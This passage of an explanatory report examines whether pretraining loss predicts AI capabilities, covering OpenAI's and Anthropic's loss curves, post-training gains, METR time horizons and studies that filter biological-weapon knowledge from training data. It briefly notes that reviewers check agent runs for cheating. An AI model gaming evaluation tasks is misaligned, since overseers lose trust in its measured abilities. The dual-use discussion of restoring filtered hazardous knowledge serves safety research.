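The least dramatic explanation for the bend in METR's chart is that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled and then caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out of its report. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Its timing matches the bend. gw also says it is widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for the two years before Spud.

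The gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 would then be five to six months. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI would have had time to fix its pretraining, apply the accumulated research and scale up with compute it already had. gw doesn't claim that this definitely happened.

If gw is right, the steep decline should end when OpenAI has worked through its backlog. An advantage of this explanation is that it relies on events people had discussed before OpenAI published the series. But it would fit almost any large improvement after a quiet period, and it doesn't predict how far the loss should fall before OpenAI has caught up.

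Another possible explanation is that AI systems are speeding up the research. Pachocki suggests that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Since he places these advances in the future, his remark is weak evidence that AI research assistance explains the 2026 decline, but it does suggest that he expects the decline to continue or speed up.

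The break could also be an artefact of measurement, as Toby Ord worries. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but considers it possible. Apart from the emphasis on code in recent models, at least two things could exaggerate the break:

- **AI-written test code.** If OpenAI's recent models wrote much of the test code, those models and their successors may find it unusually easy to predict. The loss would then fall fastest at the end of the series, even with no change in the pace of real progress.
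- **Release dates.** The chart places models by the date of their release or evaluation, and not by when pretraining ended. Suppose OpenAI finished two base models a year apart, and released one after eight months and the next after only two. They would be six months apart on the chart, and the slope between them would be twice as steep as it should be.

Neither seems likely to account for a sevenfold change alone, but together with a catch-up they could account for a fair part of it.

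Cotra and colleagues discuss what further data would help to interpret the break. Training compute is an obvious gap, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis. If OpenAI mostly caught up by training larger models, all its models should lie near one smooth curve on that chart. If better data or methods were responsible, the 2026 models should lie below the curve that fits the older ones.

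Such a chart still wouldn't show whether people or AI systems had found the improvements. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish some record of how its researchers work. Knowing the dates pretraining ended, and who wrote the test files and when, would help rule out an artefact.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published a loss curve for Anthropic's models, starting with Claude 1 in 2023. According to the Chinese report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), it ends with three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors.

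Techkoll reports METR's finding that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's was already falling.

Readers can't compare the heights of the two curves, because each company tests on its own code and one codebase may be more repetitive. oaoage relays Anthropic's view that only the slopes are comparable. Comparing slopes still requires care, because a tokeniser that produces more tokens reduces both the loss per token and its yearly fall. A ratio within one company's curve, such as METR's factor of seven, avoids this problem as long as the company keeps the same tokeniser.

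Anthropic's curve helps test gw's explanation. If pretraining had become harder for everyone after GPT-4, Anthropic's loss should have levelled off too. It didn't, which suggests that OpenAI's plateau was mostly specific to OpenAI. But Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, and catching up can't easily explain that, because Anthropic had no comparable plateau to recover from. Some of the acceleration may therefore be common to both companies, although the evidence for it at Anthropic is weak.

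According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took under 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, often far fewer, and that people tend to overestimate this compute. Better data and methods have therefore probably contributed a lot to Anthropic's progress, which would fit Patel and Han's small-scale experiments. However, the remark doesn't cover the unreleased November model, where Anthropic's loss dropped sharply.

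A similar argument concerns capability indexes, which are single scores fitted to many benchmark results. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025.

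Some people attribute the later change to coding agents that help with AI development. nostalgebraist asks why it shouldn't instead be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later at Anthropic. The question is also worth asking about loss curves, because a speed-up at the leading company can look like a speed-up in the whole field.

### When OpenAI might reach 0.69

The middle of Pachocki's next window is 0.69, which is 0.07 below the level he associates with open mathematics problems. The time to get there is

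time = (0.76 − 0.69) / yearly fall in loss

The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate. The two averages in the table are based on the assumption that OpenAI reached 0.76 in the fall of 2026. The rows based on METR's range keep the old rate at 0.022.

| Assumption | Yearly fall | Time from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before February 2026 | 0.022 | 3.2 years |
| Average since GPT-4 | 0.042 | 20 months |
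| Average since GPT-3.5 | 0.059 | 14 months |
| Four times the old rate | 0.088 | 9.5 months |
| Rate after February 2026 | 0.156 | 5.4 months |
| Ten times the old rate | 0.22 | 3.8 months |

Counting from November 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.69 around April 2027 at the new rate and early in 2030 at the old one. If gw is right about the catch-up, a long-run average is probably a better guide than the slope since February, because it includes both the stall and the recovery. That would put the date around the first half of 2028 or a few months earlier.

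A straight line also ignores the floor, which is E in the scaling law above, loss = E + λ C^(−η). Let C be effective compute (compute adjusted for better data and methods), and let η be 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration. The increase in effective compute needed to get from 0.76 to 0.69 is then

((0.76 − E) / (0.69 − E))^(1/η)

With a floor of 0.50, the factor is (0.26 / 0.19)¹⁰, or about 23. With a floor of 0.65, it is (0.11 / 0.04)¹⁰, or about 25,000. So the same small drop in loss could take one more generation of models or be out of reach for years, and there are too few published losses to tell these cases apart with any confidence.

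A forecast of the loss is at least easy to check. If someone predicts today that OpenAI will reach a loss of 0.69 by June 2027, OpenAI can test the prediction by running a model on the same files. Developers already make such forecasts internally when they plan a training run, and they can do so far more accurately than outsiders because they know how much compute they will use.

### What a model at 0.69 could do

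Even a perfect forecast of when a model will arrive would not establish what it could do. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, as objecting that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level on OpenAI's chart.

A serious objection is that Pachocki matched the abilities to the losses after OpenAI had built the models and found out what they could do. Losses have fallen over the years as abilities have grown, so one could label almost any quantity that changes over time in the same way. A chart of training budgets, or a simple timeline, would also put fluent conversation before open problems in mathematics. Pachocki admits that he doesn't know which capabilities to expect in the next window.

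The labels might still be useful if abilities had at least changed quickly when loss did. The record is not encouraging. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers fitted several kinds of trend to four measures of ability:

- the ECI
- METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time
- a combined score from mathematics benchmarks
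- a score from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

They judged each trend by how well it predicted later results it had not been fitted to. Progress on the first three measures sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. These models jumped ahead and then improved two to three times as fast as models without reasoning. Progress on WeirdML V2 did not speed up, although the data from before reasoning models covered only about a year. OpenAI's loss was almost flat during this acceleration.

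In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a matching acceleration, according to a METR research note that Techkoll describes. Someone who used changes in loss to predict changes in the pace of progress would have missed the acceleration in 2024 and then expected one in 2026 that the indices don't show.

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offer a possible explanation in the note. Models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance to reason for longer, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even if the loss hardly changes. The balance between lower loss and better use of extra tokens has varied among OpenAI's models.

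Better use of output tokens might have driven the indices up during the plateau. Pretraining might then have contributed more of the gain in 2026, keeping the overall rise steady. The researchers present this as a hypothesis in a type of note that METR reviews less than its reports. A simpler possibility is that nine months is too short for a change to stand out in a noisy index.

If they are right, loss affects ability, but a forecaster can't predict an ability from loss alone and also has to predict progress in using output tokens.

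Anthropic's November model is a small piece of evidence on the other side. Its loss was much lower, and it scored markedly higher on the company's internal capability index than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. One would expect this if a better base model makes a better agent. But it's a single case, and Anthropic may also have improved the model's post-training.

The best reply to Yudkowsky is that a loss scale can be useful even if nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Once one company has found that its models can solve open mathematics problems at a certain loss, others can use that finding. Suppose OpenAI's 0.76 model scores 0.30 bits per byte on a new shared test text, and a rival's base model reaches the same figure a year later. The rival should then take seriously the possibility that its model, after good post-training, can also do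 research-level mathematics, and test for it.

The same reasoning applies to a hazardous skill. If developers knew the loss on the shared text of the first model to break into well-defended networks, those with less advanced models would know roughly at what loss to start looking for that skill in their own. They would need to allow for differences in post-training, and a rival with a better method could get the skill at a higher loss. But they wouldn't need to work out from first principles which ability appears at which loss.

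The reply works only for developers who are following someone else. The first company to reach a loss of 0.69 has no earlier model to consult, so Yudkowsky's objection holds. The company can only extrapolate its existing models' scores to a lower loss. As the work on MMLU and GSM8K showed, that fails if those models still score zero on a skill that then appears suddenly.

Pachocki could set up a fair test of his scale before the next model arrives. OpenAI would choose difficult tasks, apply the same post-training to several of its existing base models, and fit a curve for each task. It would then publish the scores it expected at losses of 0.72 and 0.69, with error ranges, and compare them with the actual results once it had trained models to those levels. To show that loss improves the forecasts, these predictions would need to be more accurate than ones based on release date or training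 compute alone.

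## What post-training adds at the same loss

While OpenAI's loss plateaued, its models kept improving through reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and better tools and surrounding software. Forecasting what an agent can do therefore requires estimating how much these add to the base model.

### How an agent improves on an unchanged base model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a program or another model scores each attempt. Training then makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of programming exercise in one attempt out of ten. After reinforcement learning on similar exercises, it might succeed in six out of ten.

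Reasoning models also write out their working, which lets them split a problem into steps and drop an approach that fails. Published text seldom includes all of this working. A printed proof, for example, usually leaves out the failed attempts. A model can therefore get much better at reasoning without getting better at predicting ordinary text.

Tools help because they let an agent check its own work. If the model that succeeds one time in ten can run its code against reliable tests, it can keep trying until an attempt passes. With 20 independent attempts, its chance of success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, even without further training.

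Checking matters even more on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time completes a 50-step task only 36 percent of the time. If it learns to catch and fix half its mistakes, it gets 99 percent of steps right and completes the task 61 percent of the time.

Working this way takes many more output tokens, so an agent's score depends on how many the evaluator allows. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, looked for the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. Tasks that take people longer generally took agents more tokens, though the number varied widely. So an evaluator who sets one token limit for all tasks will tend to underestimate agents on the longest ones.

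Developers can also use post-training as a substitute for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer who spends $2 million on post-training could spend $20 million on pretraining instead of about $200 million. The cheaper base model would have a higher loss, but the finished model would perform about as well.

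### Equal loss, different scores

Kaplan uses models from both companies to illustrate the problem. The table shows the losses and scores from his post, as reported by 机器之心, alongside scores from Epoch AI's public version of the index. The OpenAI and Claude losses are not comparable. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is an informal name for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
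|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report on the post, gives the same scores for the four OpenAI models.

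Anthropic tested the Claude models in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models in public ones, which could distort a comparison between the companies but doesn't affect one between two OpenAI models. Epoch AI's scores put the models in the same order, and its 90 percent intervals for GPT-4.5 (134.9–139.4) and o3 (145.3–148.5) don't overlap.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. That is likely, but the scores alone can't separate its effect from those of the other changes. Epoch AI points out that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written reasoning within the same few months.

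DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, provides an even cleaner comparison. It built several models on a single base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, so their base loss is identical on any text.

| Model | Release | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | January 2025 | 139.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | 137.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.0 |

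The best of these models scores almost nine points more than the first. The March update of V3 scores four points more than the original, so that much of the gain doesn't require a dedicated reasoning model.

### Converting points into months

To get a sense of how large 22 points is, we can divide by the speed at which the best models improve. Ivanov cites an Epoch AI estimate of 16.6 points a year:

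22 / 16.6 = 1.33 years, or about 16 months

Epoch AI's data page gives a slower rate of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 22 points is about 19 months of progress.

The conversion assumes that a point on Anthropic's index equals a point on Epoch's. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, cautions that the two indexes are not directly comparable. On Epoch's index, GPT-4o and o3 are 18.3 points apart, which comes to 13 months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower one.

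No single conversion factor would reconcile Anthropic's index with Epoch's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both, while Claude Fable 5 scores 169.9 on Anthropic's and 162.5 on Epoch's, so Anthropic's scale seems more stretched at the top. But the gap between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet is slightly smaller on Anthropic's index than on Epoch's.

The calculation also assumes that a point means the same amount of progress at every level, which is hard to check for any index fitted to benchmark results. And the yearly rate comes from a trend that includes o1 and o3 themselves. As a rough estimate, then, post-training added about as much as the whole field usually gains in a year or more.

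### Where loss still ranks models well

Kaplan's examples come from 2024 and early 2025, when developers were just starting to scale up reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models from June through December 2026 look quite different. The scores below are on Anthropic's internal index, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
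| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Across these seven models, the correlation between loss and score is −0.95. In a straight-line fit, the score rises 5.6 points for each 0.01 drop in loss, with a typical error of 1.6 points. Models with lower loss score higher, except that the August model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 and also a lower score.

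The same line doesn't fit older models. At a loss of 0.279 it gives a score of about 155, but the three Sonnets with that loss scored between 130 and 140.5. Anthropic's post-training evidently improved a lot after those models, so a model with the same loss would now score much higher.

So loss can rank one company's models well over a few months, when their post-training is similar. Even this correlation is hard to interpret, because loss and post-training probably both improved from June to November. If a developer's post-training improves steadily as loss falls, the slope of the line combines the effects of both.

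### Ivanov's regression

Separating the effect of loss from the effect of date requires models with different losses at the same date and models with similar losses at different dates. Ivanov's 19 open-weight reasoning models include both.

Ivanov included every reasoning model with a known base model and an ECI score, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his machine. Using the tokeniser-corrected losses of their base models, he fitted

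ECI = a − b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date of the finished model, in years)

The coefficient c is the yearly gain at a fixed loss. He estimates it at 6.9 points, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. To put this in proportion, he applied Epoch AI's method for measuring the frontier to open-weight reasoning models. Their frontier rose by 13.3 points a year, with a 90 percent interval of 11.6 to 14.9. The ratio is

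6.9 / 13.3 = 52 percent

with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ability at a fixed loss therefore rose about half as fast as the frontier did.

Loss and release date together account for 90 percent of the variance in the scores (R² = 0.90). This gives some support to loss as a predictor, because the two numbers predict most of the models' scores fairly accurately even though the models come from several developers with different training methods.

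But the R² is for loss and date together, so it doesn't show how well loss alone would predict. The wide range of model sizes also raises it, since the largest model has about 125 times as many parameters as the smallest. Predictions would probably be weaker among models of similar strength, as with the base models that Huang and colleagues compared.

The date coefficient shows how quickly a prediction from loss goes out of date. If two models have the same loss but were released 18 months apart, the newer one should score about 10 points higher. A forecaster who fitted a line to the older models, without a term for the date, would underestimate the newer model's score by that amount.

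We can't assume that better post-training accounts for all of the 6.9 points. Later models may also have had more practice on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, and some may have used more tokens per answer. Their base models may also have improved in ways that loss on the test text doesn't reflect.

Errors in the measured losses would also inflate the figure. If newer models tend to have lower losses, these errors make the regression attribute some of the effect of loss to release date. Ivanov reduced this problem by measuring loss on several datasets. Restricting the sample to one developer changed the estimate more, but the error bars still included 52 percent.

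### Would the result hold for closed models?

Ivanov is unsure whether his estimate applies to leading closed models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Open-weight developers may have improved their models at a fixed loss partly by training on the output of stronger closed models, and the leading companies have no stronger models to learn from. But closed developers may spend more on reinforcement learning, and a limit on loss would give them a reason to spend even more.

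OpenAI's plateau allows a crude check, since the company's gains from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 came at a roughly constant loss. These are the rates on Epoch AI's index:

| Period | Points gained | Time | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o3 | 18.3 | 11 months | 20 |
| o3 to GPT-5.2 | 6.3 | 8 months | 10 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 | 24.5 | 19 months | 16 |

After the first reasoning models, OpenAI's models gained about 10 points a year at a roughly fixed loss, slightly more than the top of Ivanov's interval. Over the whole plateau they gained 16 points a year, more than twice his estimate. Each rate is calculated from only two models, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the difference between the periods is large.

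The difference arises because Ivanov studied only reasoning models. His trend measures the steady improvement after the switch to reasoning and leaves out the jump that came with it. If someone invents another method that raises ability as much as reasoning did, the gain at a fixed loss would again be much larger than 6.9 points a year, and it could not be predicted from the loss.

The gains may also be uneven across tasks. Epoch AI notes that the measures on which progress sped up with reasoning models are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because a program can check the answer. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, which tests models under the kind of conditions that developers haven't focused on in reinforcement learning. So even if an estimate of 6.9 points a year is correct for an index, it could be too high for one skill and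 too low for another.

### Measuring agents by the length of their tasks

The tests behind the ECI include plain questions and answers. Dangerous uses of AI are more likely to involve an agent working through a long task, so forecasters also follow time horizons. METR explains how it measures them in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR collects over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. For most tasks, it pays skilled people to do them and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. It then tries different tools and prompts for the model on a small set of tasks, picks a setup, and runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set. Reviewers check the runs for cheating.

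For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve. In one convenient form it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a task takes a person, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon. If t equals h, the formula gives one half. With a horizon of two hours and b = 1, the agent would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take people 30 minutes.

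A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The agent itself is usually several times faster, and its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

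The time horizon reflects post-training, tools and the surrounding software as well as the base model, so it covers much of what loss leaves out. It is also sensitive to small improvements in reliability. The example agent, with a 98 percent success rate per step, has a 50 percent horizon of 34 steps, and halving its error rate raises that to 69.

Time horizons are hard to use for exact forecasts because doublings of task length don't always add the same difficulty, and a forecaster who assumes they do will misjudge the pace of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. For these models, difficulty barely increased between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes, and then rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier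 than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The top of the scale is also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast from January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra guessed 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

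Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The old trend implied six to seven hours. But the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and the model could do most of the shorter ones. The estimate is therefore compatible with both the old trend and much faster growth. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

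METR's later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. We would expect this gap if reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer.

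Performance in real workplaces may lag further behind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from ECI scores with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use. At 80 percent success, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' tasks differ from METR's, so this doesn't prove that METR's measurements are wrong. METR describes its tasks as cleaner than most paid work and found that agents do worse on messier ones. But the ratios do show how far off a forecast of real work can be when it relies on a benchmark horizon inferred from an index.

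### Predicting agents from simpler benchmarks

Forecasters have tried to predict agents' scores from measures other than loss. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses scores on simple benchmarks. It covers 77 base models from 21 families and eight tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that best capture the differences between models. One sum, in which every benchmark has a positive weight, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation, and they interpret it as general ability. Another emphasizes reasoning, and another, in which HumanEval has by far the largest weight, mainly reflects programming. Together, the three accounted for about 97 percent of the variation.

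To predict a harder test, they put the components through an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α + Σ βₖ Sₖ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Sₖ is a model's value on component k, and the fit determines α and the weights βₖ. If a model's weighted total rises from −4 to −2 and then to 0, its predicted score rises from 2 percent to 12 percent and then to 50 percent. Equal steps in general ability can therefore look like a sudden jump on a hard benchmark.

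General ability is a better basis for forecasts than training compute, because model families differ greatly in how much ability they gain from the same compute. In Ruan and colleagues' fits, ten times as much compute raised general ability by 0.52 units for Meta's Llama 2 models but only 0.13 for its older OPT models. Loss has the same advantage over compute.

Ruan and colleagues report that their method accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on two sets of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, using models weaker than GPT-3.5. Programming ability mattered most. This is encouraging for forecasters who have only loss to work with, because loss on code might capture some of that ability's importance, though a single loss figure for general text would miss it.

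However, the prediction was about models from before reasoning models became widespread. Ruan and colleagues also showed they could predict the gains from some post-training techniques, such as prompting a model to reason step by step. Those techniques already existed when they did the fitting, so this is different from predicting what a new kind of training will add.

### Predicting agents from the calendar

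Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares six ways to forecast how well the best agent will perform at a given date. Two predict a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. The other four first estimate an intermediate measure of ability and then predict the score from it. That measure is either Ruan and colleagues' general component or a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two models' answers.

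Researchers tested the six methods on past results for 38 models and six benchmarks. They chose to predict the Elo rating from the release date with a straight line, and the benchmark score from the Elo rating with an S-shaped curve, partly because the data were easy to get. They made separate forecasts for agents with basic software and agents that people had optimized for the task.

| Benchmark | Basic agent, January 2026 | Optimized agent, January 2026 | Date of reaching a high score | 95 percent interval |
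|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | no forecast | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

A high score means 90 percent on the first two benchmarks for optimized agents, and 1.0 on RE-Bench for basic agents, which matches an expert's score. The intervals are wide because the forecasts are based on few leading models. Apollo Research also warns that the method leaves out the recent growth in computation per answer, so some of its researchers expected the forecasts to be too low.

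The most useful comparison for judging loss is between the basic and the optimized agent. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts for these two agents in the same month differ by 33 points, and much of that gap comes from software and prompting. Huang and colleagues fitted a line between compression of code and coding scores with a typical error of four points, but they tested base models on short exercises in a standard setup. For a modern coding agent, uncertainty about elicitation could easily be several times larger than any error in the line.

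On Cybench the gap was only 11 points. Apollo Research thinks this reflects how little effort people had put into optimizing agents for the benchmark. If so, scores on hazardous tasks that few people have worked on have the most room to rise at an unchanged loss.

### What loss offers that the other predictors don't

The alternatives have the advantage of reflecting post-training, at least partly, but most of them arrive late:

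| Predictor | When a developer can know it | Does it reflect post-training? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Only if it includes post-training compute |
| Loss | During and after pretraining | No |
| Release date | Once the schedule is set | Only as far as past trends continue |
| Simple benchmarks | Partly on the base model, fully after post-training | Yes, on the finished model |
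| Elo rating | After people have used the finished model | Yes |

Release date looks like a surprisingly strong predictor here, since it takes no effort to measure and tracks the average improvement in post-training across the field. But it gives the same forecast for every model released in the same month. Ivanov's regression suggests that loss and release date work best together, with loss separating strong base models from weak ones and the date providing an estimate of current post-training.

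His regression predicts the ECI, though, and going from there to an agent's performance adds another step with its own error. To skip that step, a researcher could fit METR's time horizons directly:

ln h = a − b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

There is little data for this. Losses are easy to measure for open-weight models, but METR has concentrated on the leading systems, which are mostly closed. Its updates list only a few open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-V3, some Qwen models and Kimi K2 Thinking. With so few points, the fit could hardly separate the effect of loss from the effect of the date. OpenAI and Anthropic could do better because they know the losses of all their own base models and could run every agent built on them through the same long tasks.

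## Whether loss tracks cyber, biological and AI-research capabilities

An index or a time horizon combines many kinds of task, so even a good forecast of either does not show whether an agent could break into a hospital's network or help someone make a biological weapon. Loss could still give a useful warning if these skills improved in line with general ability. The evidence on whether they do is strongest in biology, where researchers have deliberately separated biological skills from general ability.

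### Removing biological knowledge from the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For the others, they first removed documents on dual-use biology, which is research that could help both medicine and weapons makers.

O'Brien and colleagues flagged documents that contained two or more specialist terms from a list, then used a small language model to decide which of these to discard. In the strictest version of the filter, they skipped this review and discarded every flagged document, or 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training stage. They repeated a little of the remaining text when training the filtered models, so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

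To test for hazardous knowledge, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark of harmless facts related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, and they had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50 percent, so they needed stricter versions. In one version, they showed the model each answer separately and counted the one with the lowest length-adjusted perplexity as its choice.

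The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline on general tests, including HellaSwag and the parts of MMLU unrelated to biology.

Anthropic researchers ran a similar experiment. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models on what was left. They report a 33 percent reduction in accuracy on harmful questions, measured relative to chance. The underlying figures in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* are 33.7 percent before filtering and 30.8 percent after. If chance is 25 percent, the reduction is

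(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33 percent

The effect is real but amounts to 2.9 percentage points in a model that had little knowledge to begin with. Scores on MMLU, code and prose held steady.

Filtering can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, by researchers from Anthropic and Stanford, tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, the filtering reduced medical ability about as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would, but the models kept their ability in related fields.

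### What filtering does to the loss

Most of these general tests were benchmarks, so we have to infer that general loss also stayed about the same. It probably did. Suppose specialist text on dangerous pathogens makes up one token in 10,000 of a general test set, and filtering raises the loss on those tokens by 0.5. The average loss then rises by 0.00005. Before 2026, OpenAI's loss used to fall by more than that in a single day.

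A crude filter would raise the average loss more because it also removes harmless biology. If loss rose by 0.1 on the 8.4 percent of text that the strict filter catches, the average would rise by about 0.008. A forecaster could tell from the average that the model was slightly weaker, but not that the weakness was in biology.

Two models with almost the same loss can therefore differ greatly in hazardous knowledge, though O'Brien and colleagues created this difference on purpose. Among models trained on unfiltered web text, a model with lower general loss probably does know more virology. But several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, and O'Brien and colleagues note that none gives precise details. Comparing loss across companies could be misleading for this reason alone.

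### Knowledge that arrives later

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the relevant abstract. An agent with a search tool could therefore make up for some of its base model's missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such an agent may add little danger, since a person could run the same search. This is less reassuring if the agent can combine many sources better than the person can.

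Fine-tuning can also restore the knowledge. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of specialist text, over ten times as much as models given safeguards after pretraining. But this training took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good data would be the main obstacle, because creating the WMDP benchmark cost over $200,000. None of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

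O'Brien later wrote that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models improve. If so, general loss could become more informative about biological risk, because a stronger reasoner needs less stored knowledge to use a document it has just read.

WMDP-Bio also tests facts, and O'Brien and colleagues say that biological risk may depend on other abilities, such as using tools or interpreting images. Their experiments show that knowledge can vary independently of general ability, but they don't show how much harder actual misuse would become.

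Developers' own warnings are also some evidence against relying on loss. In 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, as a precaution. That agent came out during the long plateau in OpenAI's loss, so loss alone gave little reason to expect a higher level of biological risk that year. Because both decisions were precautionary, they are weak evidence of when the ability appeared.

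### Cyberattack: two trends in the same year

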